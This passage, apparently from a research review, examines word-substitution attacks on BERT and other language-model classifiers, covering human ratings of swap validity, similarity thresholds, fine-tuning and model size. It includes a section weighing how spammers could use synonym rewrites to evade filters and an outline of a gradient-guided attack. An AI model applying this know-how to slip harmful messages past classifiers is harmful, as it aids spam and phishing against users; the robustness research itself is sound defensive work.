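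Attacks using GPT-2 mixtures lowered BERT's accuracy to 8.8% on AG News with an average of 107 queries, 8.5% on IMDB with 116 and 2.6% on Yelp with 43. The same mixtures lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on AG News to 10.7% with 130 queries. The attacker needs to see only the classifier's predicted label.

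## Whether the successful swaps keep the meaning

The success rates in the previous section count every rewrite that changes the classifier's label, even if it also changes the text's meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a film review, in which TextFooler replaced "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" with "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its prediction from positive to negative, and many human readers would agree with the new label. If most successful attacks are like this one, BERT's low accuracy under attack is weak evidence of how it responds to real synonyms.

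### Human ratings of individual swaps

Hauser, Meng and colleagues tested this objection on four attacks in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021). They fine-tuned base BERT on AG News and on short Yelp reviews, reaching 94.6% and 97.3% accuracy, and attacked 1,000 test texts from each data set. They then paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the swaps.

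For each attack, the workers saw 100 pairs of words on their own and another 100 swaps in context, shown in a window of 11 words with the changed word highlighted. They rated how far they agreed that the change preserves the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), where 5 means "somewhat agree" and 6 means "agree". Hauser and colleagues averaged the answers of ten workers for each word pair and five for each swap in context.

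| Attack | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Above 5 in context | Above 6 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | 12% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | 3% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | 2% |

TextFooler's swaps got the best ratings, but the workers accepted only about a quarter of them. TextFooler also did best overall in the human evaluation in *Elephant in the Room* (2020), so the other attacks are unlikely to do better. PWWS's rating fell by more than a point when the workers saw the context, because WordNet often supplies a synonym for a different sense of the word. BAE has the strictest limit on sentence similarity of the four but got the worst ratings, probably because its candidates only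 have to fit the gap.

The ratings depend on how researchers word the question. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, so Hauser and colleagues added a note explaining that fitting the same sentence isn't enough. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two texts "similar" when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They therefore asked raters directly whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

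### From valid swaps to valid attacks

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

p(valid attack) = Σ p(i) · p(valid swap)ⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words. With TextFooler's 0.24 for p(valid swap), an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance is 0.24² = 5.8% for two words and 0.24³ = 1.4% for three.

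Attacks that swap many words add almost nothing to the total share of rewrites that keep the meaning. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on the AG News training set, it replaced 24% of the words on average, or about ten words in a typical article. If each swap independently has a 24% chance of keeping the meaning, the chance that all ten do is 0.24¹⁰, or less than one in a million. On Yelp, 26% of the rewrites changed only one or two words. If half of those changed one word, the one-word and two-word rewrites would together contribute 0.13 × 24% + 0.13 × 5.8% = 3.9%.

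This is close to the paper's own estimate of about 4% for TextFooler at a threshold of 5. The estimates are slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks are invalid.

The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but argue that the estimate is probably too high, since a reader who accepts each of several changes separately may reject them together. The estimate could also be too low, because some texts may contain many words with good synonyms and others almost none, which would concentrate the valid swaps in certain texts. In the extreme case, if 24% of the texts had only valid swaps and the rest had none, 24% of the attacks would be valid however many words they changed.

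The 4% also covers only the attacks that TextFooler found. On AG News, it implies that TextFooler found a valid attack for about 85% × 4% = 3.4% of the texts. A program that searched only for valid swaps might find valid attacks for more texts.

### Stricter limits on similarity

Attacks can filter out bad candidates by requiring a minimum similarity between the old and new words, or between the old and new sentences. Hauser and colleagues found that workers accepted swaps more often when they scored high on either measure. They then added a minimum word similarity of 0.5, measured in counter-fitted vectors, to the three attacks that had none.

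| Attack | AG News, original | AG News, with limit | Yelp, original | Yelp, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 65.0% | 16.4% | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

Most of the successes of these attacks therefore depended on words that aren't close neighbours of the ones they replaced.

The version of TextFooler that Hauser and colleagues used already had this limit, but its sentence-similarity check compared each new text with the previous one instead of the original. The text could therefore drift further from the original with every swap. The check required a cosine similarity of at least 0.878, which allows the sentence vector to turn by about 29° at each step. In the worst case, three steps turn it by 86°, which leaves a cosine of 0.07.

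When Hauser and colleagues kept the same limits but compared every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With limits of 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences, it fell to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.

Morris and colleagues had already tested stricter similarity limits. They used human ratings on a five-point scale to find the similarity at which people on average agree that the meaning is the same, which was 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They added these limits and an automatic grammar checker to TextFooler, then used it to attack fine-tuned BERT classifiers.

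| Data set | Success, TextFooler | Success, strict limits | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The word limit had the largest effect. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two checks, the success rate on Yelp went back up to 74.6%. Removing the sentence limit raised it to 22.9%, and removing the grammar checker to 5.8%.

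Morris and colleagues tested whether a weak search explained the low success rate by replacing TextFooler's greedy search with a genetic algorithm on MR. The success rate rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, although the genetic algorithm made about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27. This suggests that few rewrites within the limits fool BERT, and that the greedy search finds most of them.

Neither group ran the stricter attacks on an LSTM or a word-counting classifier, so these results don't show that contextual embeddings make BERT stable. TextFooler had to change more words to fool BERT than to fool the LSTM, so counting only valid attacks might increase BERT's lead. But an older network might also withstand most attacks under these strict limits.

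### What the limits let through

Unless the thresholds allow real synonyms, the low success rates do not show that BERT withstands them. Hauser and colleagues point out that the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 exclude many swaps that their workers accepted.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) examined 4,140 AG News texts in which PWWS had fooled BERT. They used a program to guess the sense of each original word from its context, then checked whether the replacement was a WordNet synonym for that sense. Of the 26,600 swaps, 20.2% were synonyms for the guessed sense and 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense. In an article about a poisoned politician, one swap changed "his blood", which a scientist had analysed, to "his lineage".

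They also took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News and generated 30 candidates for each from three sources. The table shows how many of the 30 fell into each group on average. "Other forms" are words like "recommends" or "recommendation" for "recommend".

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other forms | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
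| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

These figures probably make the candidates look worse than they are. Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to judge the last group, and a word can be an acceptable replacement even if WordNet doesn't list it as a synonym. Hauser's workers accepted 24% of the swaps TextFooler actually made, far more than the 0.7% of its candidates that match the sense in WordNet. TextFooler's filters may account for part of the difference.

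A similarity limit should remove the bad candidates and keep the good ones. Chiang and Lee tested how well word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other kinds of words, using a score that is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing. The score was 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms. Against other forms of the same word it was 0.433, so these forms tend to be closer to the original word than its right-sense synonyms are.

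Raising the minimum word similarity to 0.9 therefore favours changed word endings over real synonyms. In Chiang and Lee's samples from the strict version of TextFooler, "world oil market" became "world oil marketed" and "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted". The grammar checker should have caught such errors, but it misses many. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it detected an average of 0.97 errors per text.

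Sentence similarity has a related weakness. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per text and found that antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even when the replacements were random common words, similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, and many attacks set their minimum at 0.85 or lower. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020), however, reports that the same encoder is effective as a filter. The results may depend on the minimum, since 0.98 rejects many changes that 0.85 accepts.

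The success rates of 5% to 15% therefore cover only a narrow set of swaps, many of them different forms of the same word. The strict attack never tries replacing "prize" with "award" if their similarity is below 0.9. BERT could be more vulnerable to real synonyms than these figures suggest, and a single valid swap sometimes fools a classifier. In *TextAttack* (2020), the paper that introduced the software library, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" completely changes the model's prediction.

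### Changed meaning, same label

A swap can change the meaning of a text without changing the label a reader would give it. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the attack replaced "Congress" with "Senate" and "final" with "ultimate" in a news article. A strict judge would reject the first swap, because the Senate is only part of Congress. But the article's topic is the same, so a topic classifier that changes its label has made a mistake.

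Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured meaning and label separately. They collected film and service reviews of up to 50 words that nine attacks had changed enough to fool DistilBERT classifiers, mixed them with unaltered reviews, and showed them to 378 people. The participants said whether each review was positive or negative and whether they thought a computer had altered it. They also compared altered reviews with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the altered versions kept the meaning.

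| Attack | Readers gave the correct label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Suspected as altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

Readers labelled TextFooler's rewrites almost as accurately as unaltered reviews, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. So most of TextFooler's successes on reviews seem to be real mistakes by the classifier, even though Hauser estimated that only about 4% of them are valid. If readers gave 85.9% of the rewrites in Hauser's Yelp test their original labels, excluding the rest would lower the success rate only from 90% to about 78%. The objection is much stronger for BAE, because readers choosing between two labels would be right 50% of the time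 by guessing.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that readers were no worse at labelling reviews in which the attack had changed more words, although the readers found the meaning less clear and less well preserved. Hauser's formula, in which validity falls quickly with each extra swap, may therefore suit the strict test of meaning but not a test of whether readers can still label the review correctly.

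Sentiment is an easy label to preserve, since the words that the attack leaves alone often show whether the writer liked the film. Labels that depend on exact meaning are harder to preserve. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that human accuracy on TextFooler's rewrites fell to 71.5% on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing. One swap changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer".

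Newer attacks still often fail to preserve meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a manual evaluation in which judges found that only 7% of the texts altered by BeamAttack kept their original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. However, BeamAttack can also delete words, and 96% of the judged texts targeted a version of RoBERTa trained to resist attacks, which probably took more drastic changes to fool.

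*LBA* (2026) used the language model GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original MR reviews correctly, but its consistency score, apparently the share of texts it still labelled correctly after an attack, was 61% to 66% across the five attacks. On AG News, it labelled 89.4% of the originals correctly, and its consistency score was between 76% and 82% for three of the attacks. Some of this drop may come from GPT-4o's mistakes rather than changes in meaning, because a language model can misclassify texts after the same swaps as BERT.

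### Why invalid swaps fool BERT

Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original words and their replacements occurred in the training data. On AG News, the median word that TextFooler removed occurred 736 times and the median replacement 18 times. On Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19. BERT had therefore seen few or no examples of how most of the replacements relate to the labels.

On AG News, 67% of the words that TextFooler removed were most frequent under the correct label, compared with 25% of the replacements. With four labels, chance would also give 25%, so TextFooler seems to succeed mainly by removing evidence for the correct label, much as swapping in a word outside the vocabulary does in a bag-of-words model. Only 16% of the replacements from PWWS and 9% of those from BAE were most frequent under the correct label, so these replacements tended to add evidence for a wrong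 label.

Hauser and colleagues remark that nobody would be surprised if such swaps fooled a bag-of-words model. But the swaps also fool BERT, and this counts against the idea that the surrounding words make up for an unfamiliar one, whether or not the swaps are valid.

### What a spammer needs

For a spammer, a rewrite works if it gets past the filter and the reader then calls the number or follows the link. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that the rules for an attack should come from realistic security scenarios, which often don't require small or unnoticeable changes. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) apply this argument to text, proposing to test attacks on security tasks and judge them by what real attackers want. They use simple rules to imitate such attackers. On this view, a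 swap that Hauser's workers would reject can still help a message evade a classifier.

Morris and colleagues accept that the right limits depend on the situation. They mention that people who download an illegally shared PDF know someone has altered it and don't mind as long as they can read it. Someone looking for cheap medicine might likewise tolerate strange wording in an advertisement.

Dyrmishi and colleagues take the opposite view of messages that have to deceive, arguing that a phishing email with awkward vocabulary and grammar has little effect because it makes readers suspicious. Their participants suspected 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the unaltered ones.

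Suspicion has a cost for the spammer, but it doesn't necessarily make the attack pointless. Let d be the share of messages that the filter delivers and r the share of delivered messages that get a response. Rewriting gets more responses if

d′ r′ > d r

where d′ and r′ are the shares after rewriting. Suppose that only readers who don't suspect a message respond to it, and that Dyrmishi's figures apply to spam. The unsuspecting share falls from 79% to 40%, so r halves, and rewriting pays if it more than doubles the share delivered. Salman's keyword attack raised the share that got past BERT from 10.2% to 22.2%, which would be just enough. A query-guided attack that raised it from 10% to 80% would still pay if the new wording put off five out of six readers who would have responded.

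Dyrmishi's participants knew that some texts were computer-altered and looked for signs of it, so ordinary readers may notice less. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), even people who knew that an academic paper contained altered text had difficulty finding synonym swaps. But some of TextFooler's rewrites are hard to understand. In one of Chiang and Lee's samples, a warning about painkillers from "Doctors in the United States" becomes one from "Medecine in the United Nations". An offer rewritten like that might get past a filter but fail to attract buyers.

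*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) calls synonym attacks implausible in spamming. It also considers them harder to compute than misspellings because they need resources such as dictionaries or word embeddings. Paraphrasing tools like the one Salman and colleagues used have since made rewording much easier, and their example about an "Economic Support Compensation" is easy to read.

The security argument therefore implies that Hauser's validity test is too strict for spam, but it doesn't justify counting every changed label as a successful evasion. Deciding between these standards would require measuring r′, by showing people the original and rewritten spam and recording how many would respond. The studies discussed here use proxy measures instead. *Q-FAKER* (2025), for example, tests its attack on spam but judges the quality of the rewrites by sentence similarity, fluency and the number of added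 grammatical errors.

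## How fine-tuning, model size and the kind of label change the result

Most of the BERT classifiers in the query-guided tests were fine-tuned, had about 110 million parameters and predicted sentiment or topic. A classifier with a frozen encoder, many more parameters or a different kind of label could respond differently to the same word substitutions.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

None of the studies discussed here tests the same word swaps on both a frozen encoder and a fine-tuned copy of it. Frozen BERT lost 1.4 points of recall under the heavier Mad-lib attack, and the small fine-tuned BERT in the later text-message study lost 1.8 points under keyword replacement. But the two studies used different messages, swaps and encoders, so these figures don't show which approach is more stable.

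Under the margin condition, fine-tuning can make a filter more or less stable. It pushes the two classes apart, which usually widens the margin, but it can also push synonyms apart. Suppose a swap changes a frozen filter's score by 0.1, which is 25% of its margin of 0.4. If fine-tuning raises the margin to 4, the filter becomes more stable if the same swap now changes the score by less than 1, which is 25% of the new margin, and less stable if the change is larger.

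The most direct evidence so far concerns static embeddings. In Salman's experiment, two networks with Word2Vec vectors lost less recall when the vectors stayed fixed than when training adjusted them, though the differences were small.

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W is 768 × 768 and B has eight columns, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

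Yang and colleagues attacked the models with synonym swaps on IMDB film reviews and found almost no difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains fewer parameters. The attack success rate was 83.5% with full fine-tuning and 83.1% with LoRA for one model, 18.5% and 18.6% for a second, and 16.5% and 16.8% for a third. This doesn't test frozen features, because LoRA's additions change the output of every layer and can still move the embeddings of "prize" and "award" apart.

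Prefix-tuning also keeps the original weights fixed and trains a short series of extra vectors that the model processes along with the text. Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, report that prefix-tuning is still not robust to attacks on the text, so freezing the weights isn't enough to protect a classifier.

### Does fine-tuning discard useful features?

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* that fine-tuning makes a model forget general features of language that would help it resist word substitutions. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the pre-trained weights only as a starting point, and its training objective doesn't reward the model for keeping what it learned before. A small labelled data set may also be easy to fit with a few telltale words.

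Dong and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data, because these texts differ from those used in pre-training and the model needs more passes to learn from them. They found that the weights kept moving further from their pre-trained values during this training, and that they also moved further when more emphasis was put on resisting attacks. They acknowledge that this distance is an imperfect measure, because what matters is how much the model's outputs change.

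Their remedy, RIFT (Robust Informative Fine-Tuning), keeps a frozen copy of the encoder and compares the two encoders' outputs during training. Let S be the vector from the encoder in training, T the vector from the frozen copy, and Y the label. RIFT aims to maximise

I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right rewards vectors that predict the label. The second rewards vectors that preserve what the frozen encoder knows about a text beyond its label.

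These quantities are hard to compute, so the program minimises a substitute:

−log q(y | s) + β KL( q(· | s) ‖ q(· | ŝ) ) + α L

Here s and ŝ are the vectors of the original and attacked texts, and q gives the classifier's probabilities. The first term penalises wrong labels, and the second penalises predictions that change under attack (KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities). L is the term for remembering. For a group of texts with the same label, it is, up to a constant, the average of

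−log [ exp f(ŝᵢ, tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(ŝᵢ, tⱼ) ]

where tⱼ is the frozen encoder's vector for the unmodified text j, and f is a learned similarity score. This term is small when the vector of an attacked text is easy to match to the frozen vector of its original.

Suppose the group contains three spam messages and, after an attack, the first message's vector has scores of 4, 2.5 and 2 with the three frozen vectors. The softmax gives the correct match a probability of 0.74, so the loss is 0.31. If the encoder had retained only the information that the messages are spam, all three scores would be equal and the loss would be ln 3, or 1.10.

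Dong and colleagues compared RIFT with adversarial training alone and with two simpler ways to limit forgetting. One penalises distance from the pre-trained weights. The other, Mixout, randomly resets some weights to their pre-trained values during training. The table shows accuracy under attack by a genetic algorithm that searches for synonyms that make the classifier err.

| Data set and encoder | Adversarial training alone | With weight penalty | With Mixout | RIFT |
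|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 74.8% | 73.9% | 75.4% | 77.2% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 70.3% | 69.3% | 70.6% | 73.5% |
| SNLI, BERT | 75.7% | 75.2% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 82.6% | 81.2% | 82.6% | 83.5% |

RIFT improved accuracy by 0.9 to 3.2 points under the genetic attack and by 1.2 to 3.0 points under PWWS. Penalising changes to the pre-trained weights slightly lowered accuracy under the genetic attack in all four cases, so staying close to those weights did not help by itself.

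RIFT's gains support the forgetting argument, but some of them may come from training the encoder to undo word swaps rather than from preserving what it learned in pretraining. The term L trains this directly, because it compares the attacked text with the frozen vector of the *original* text.

Giving the remembering term more weight didn't always help either. With BERT on IMDB, accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 74.8% to 77.2% as the weight, α, increased from 0 to 0.1, then fell to 76.2% at 0.3. Dong and colleagues suggest that a large α makes the model neglect the classification task. They also tried the remembering term without adversarial training, but report only that it raised RoBERTa's clean accuracy on IMDB by about 0.3%, so their experiments don't show how much of an ordinary fine-tuned model's weakness comes from forgetting.

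*ROSE* (2022) similarly argues that some updates during fine-tuning make the model rely on superficial cues, and proposes filtering out those updates.

### The new classification head

Another possible cause of weakness is the classification head, which usually starts with random weights. The encoder's first updates pass through these weights, so it initially adapts to a head that hasn't learned anything. To avoid this, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, tested adding a phrase such as "This movie is ___" to each text and letting the model fill the gap, as it had learned to do in pre-training. A word such as "great" in the gap counts as a positive label.

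Each method fine-tuned all of RoBERTa's weights. The table shows accuracy in percent. In these tests, TextBugger takes its replacement words from counter-fitted vectors, as TextFooler does. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Data set | Method | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | New head | 93.6 | 40.2 | 65.4 | 70.3 |
| | Fill the gap | 93.9 | 46.9 | 69.8 | 78.1 |
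| AG News | New head | 94.5 | 42.9 | 61.8 | 79.1 |
| | Fill the gap | 94.3 | 51.5 | 68.7 | 85.3 |
| BoolQ | New head | 80.6 | 28.2 | 38.3 | 48.1 |
| | Fill the gap | 82.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 61.5 |

Filling the gap preserved 4 to 15 more points of accuracy under attack, while clean accuracy barely changed. This suggests that two classifiers can perform equally well on ordinary text but respond differently to word substitutions.

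To find out why the gap-filling model was more robust, Raman and colleagues added extra random weights to it, and its robustness fell sharply. Removing a randomly initialised 768 × 768 layer from the standard head made that model more robust. Without pre-training, the two methods were about equally robust. Answer words unrelated to the labels, such as "jack" and "jill", worked about as well as related ones. The advantage therefore seems to come from reusing the pre-trained task and avoiding new random weights.

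Yang and colleagues' results are similar. They tested six sizes of OPT, a family of text-generating models, both with a classification head and with the model generating the label as a word. The attack succeeded more often with the head at five of the six sizes. The difference was 8.5 points for the smallest model (31.5% against 23.0%) but only 1.4 points for the largest. They attribute the difference to their attack, which uses gradients and can find the most damaging direction more easily when the model has a head. That explanation doesn't apply to Raman's results, because the attacks used there, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, don't use gradients.

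A frozen encoder would avoid damage from a randomly initialised head, since training can't change the encoder's vectors. The head would still have to learn which differences between those vectors to ignore. Neither study tested this setup.

### Further rounds of fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. For *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024), Qin, Li and colleagues collected 45,688 text classifiers from Hugging Face and attacked 20 of them, including ten pairs or longer chains in which one classifier was fine-tuned from another. The attacks succeeded 52.7% of the time on average. Further fine-tuning increased the success rate by an average of 12.6% with BERT-type models, but tended to reduce it with models based on Electra, another pre-trained encoder.

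71.3% of the texts that fooled the earlier model in a chain also fooled the later one. A spammer could therefore test attacks on a public model, then use them against a private filter built from it. The six attack methods may have included changes to characters as well as words, so this figure may not measure synonym swaps alone.

Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in T5, a language model that handles every task by generating text. They compared it with Flan-T5, a version that Google had trained further on more than a thousand tasks. Synonym swaps on IMDB fooled Flan-T5 more often at four of five sizes. With 3 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 74.9% of the time against Flan-T5 and 64.4% against T5. The researchers suggest that the extra training included tasks like IMDB, which made the influential words easier for the attack to find.

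Fine-tuning doesn't always make a classifier fragile. The BERT spam filters in the later text-message study ranged from very stable to very fragile under the same replacements.

### Larger models and attacks that add text

A larger model might represent synonyms better because it has more parameters and has learned from more text. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using classifiers built from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They gave each model a new classification head and fine-tuned it on 20,000 labelled examples per task.

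All three attacks added text to the end of the message and left the original words in place, so none was a word substitution attack. The simplest added ten random tokens and tried new sets until one worked. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) used gradients to improve ten added tokens one at a time. BEAST built a 25-token suffix, keeping the most damaging candidates as it went.

Larger Pythia models resisted the GCG attack much better on IMDB. It fooled the smallest model nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam emails, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to fool on IMDB, but not on spam.

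Every Pythia model scored at least 98% on unmodified emails, so poor clean accuracy can't explain the spam result. The result shows that a large, accurate spam classifier isn't necessarily robust to manipulation. But it has limited relevance to synonym substitution, because a model could ignore a strange suffix and still be misled by a synonym such as "award", or the reverse.

### Larger models and word swaps

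Yang and colleagues did use word swaps. Their attack has access to the model's weights and works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient v of the model's error with respect to the word vectors, and use it to pick an influential word.
2. List possible replacements and discard those whose cosine similarity to the original word is too low.
3. For each remaining candidate, compute the change r in the text's vector, and choose the word with the largest |r · v| / ‖v‖.
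4. Make the swap and repeat.

The third step relies on the earlier point that the direction of a move matters as well as its length.

The tests covered T5, OPT and Meta's Llama on five data sets, including MRPC, which is used to test whether a model can identify sentences with the same meaning, and DBpedia, which is used for sorting encyclopedia entries by topic. The figures are attack success rates.

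| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | MRPC | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million | 84.9% | 73.0% | 95.9% | 58.1% | 59.5% |
| T5, 770 million | 83.1% | 94.0% | 77.7% | 29.0% | 24.6% |
| T5, 11 billion | 66.0% | 76.7% | 92.0% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| OPT, 125 million | 23.0% | 15.9% | 21.8% | 25.9% | 27.9% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 18.6% | 12.9% | 15.5% | 28.3% | 28.0% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 15.0% | 18.5% | 11.6% | 18.1% | 20.2% |
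| Llama, 7 billion | 13.5% | 15.3% | 11.0% | 21.6% | 23.3% |
| Llama, 13 billion | 13.0% | 15.7% | 11.9% | 17.7% | 26.6% |

Size helped most when T5 classified topics. On DBpedia, the attack success rate fell from 59.5% with the smallest model to 11.1% with the largest. On SST-2, the largest T5 was slightly easier to fool than the smallest, although it was nearly six points more accurate on unmodified text. OPT generally improved with size, but the attack success rate on SST-2 rose from 10.4% with 6.7 billion parameters to 18.5% with 13 billion. Llama's two sizes gave similar results.

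Two of the T5 figures are uncertain. The paper also gives the IMDB result for the largest model as the result for Flan-T5, alongside a figure of 47.5% for T5 itself, so the two may have been mixed up. On AG News, the reported accuracies before and after the attack imply a success rate of 8%, not 15.3%. Both corrections would strengthen the evidence that larger T5 models resist attacks better.

Model family made a larger difference than size. Yang and colleagues conclude that OPT and Llama, which use only a decoder (the part of a transformer that generates text), are more robust than T5, which combines an encoder and a decoder. But the attack replaced only 3% to 7% of the words in IMDB reviews when it targeted OPT, compared with 7% to 14% for T5, so it may have searched less effectively against OPT. BERT is an encoder without a decoder, so these results don't show how robust it would be compared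 with these models.

Some replacements were also poor. In one restaurant review, "Waitress messed up 2 orders" became "Waitress eventhough up 2 orders". As with TextFooler, if the search was thorough, a low attack success rate is stronger evidence of stability than a high success rate is of weakness.

*FLUKE* (2025) tested three larger models, all versions of Llama-3.1, on mathematical word problems and measured how fragile they were to small changes in the wording. When concepts were changed, fragility was 12% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 1% with 70 billion and 5% with 405 billion. Under negation it was 22%, 17% and 18%. Most of the gain came from the first increase in size, and even the largest model had trouble when one small word reversed a meaning. These models generated answers to problems, so the results are weak evidence about a classifier that uses a large model's vectors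 as features.

In Mahajan's 2025 measurements, replacing words with synonyms turned the sentence vector further in LLaMA3 than in the smaller encoder SimCSE, so a larger model doesn't always keep the vector closer to the original. These angles don't show whether a classifier would change its label, and none of the studies discussed here tests a classifier head on frozen large-model vectors against synonyms chosen by querying the classifier.

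A BERT model doesn't have to be large to remain stable under word swaps chosen independently of the model, since a newly trained BERT filter much smaller than base BERT withstood keyword replacement.

### Labels that depend on exact meaning

A classifier should ignore a synonym swap only if the correct label stays the same. The tests with human readers suggested that swaps preserve the correct label more often for sentiment than for labels that depend on exact meaning.

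The number of words that support a label may also matter, and this could make topic labels harder to attack than sentiment labels. Suppose a sentiment classifier's margin of 2 comes mainly from the word "delicious", while a topic classifier's margin of 2 comes from ten words about football that contribute 0.2 each. An attacker can change the sentiment label by replacing "delicious" with a synonym that contributes nothing, but may have to replace all ten football words to change the topic label.

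The results from Yang and colleagues only partly fit this idea. The largest T5 was much harder to fool on the two topic data sets than on the other three. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with swaps fooling it 18% to 27% of the time on topics and 11% to 16% on the other tasks. The effect of the kind of label may therefore depend on the model.

Dong's ordinary fine-tuned BERT provides a clearer comparison between sentiment and exact meaning. Using its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack, the approximate success rates are:

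| Attack | IMDB (sentiment) | SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 59% | 55% |
| PWWS | 56% | 78% |

Dong and colleagues estimate that an attacker can choose from an average of 6.5⁴ (about 1,800) combinations of substitutions per SNLI text, compared with 6¹⁰⁸ (about 10⁸⁴) per IMDB review. PWWS still succeeded more often on SNLI, so even a small set of possible swaps can greatly reduce accuracy when the label depends on a few words.

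Raman's results with the standard head show a similar difference. TextFooler succeeded against RoBERTa about 57% of the time on SST-2, 55% on AG News and 65% on BoolQ. BERT-Attack succeeded 25%, 16% and 40% of the time. To answer a question about a passage, the model must relate the question's wording to the passage's, and swapping a word can break this connection. RoBERTa was also less accurate on BoolQ before the attack, so smaller margins may explain part of the difference.

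Some of these successes may be correct responses to changed meanings. A sentence that implies "the man is sleeping" may not imply "the man is dozing". A defence that makes a model ignore all such differences would improve its measured robustness but could make it worse at the task.

Some misinformation labels depend on a text's exact meaning, and others depend partly on its wording. If the label records whether a claim agrees with the evidence, a synonym with a slightly different sense can make a true claim false. Propaganda labels depend partly on loaded language, so an attacker who replaces "regime" with "government" leaves the facts the same but removes some of the evidence for the label, and may really make the text less propagandistic.

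### Labels that depend on the words themselves

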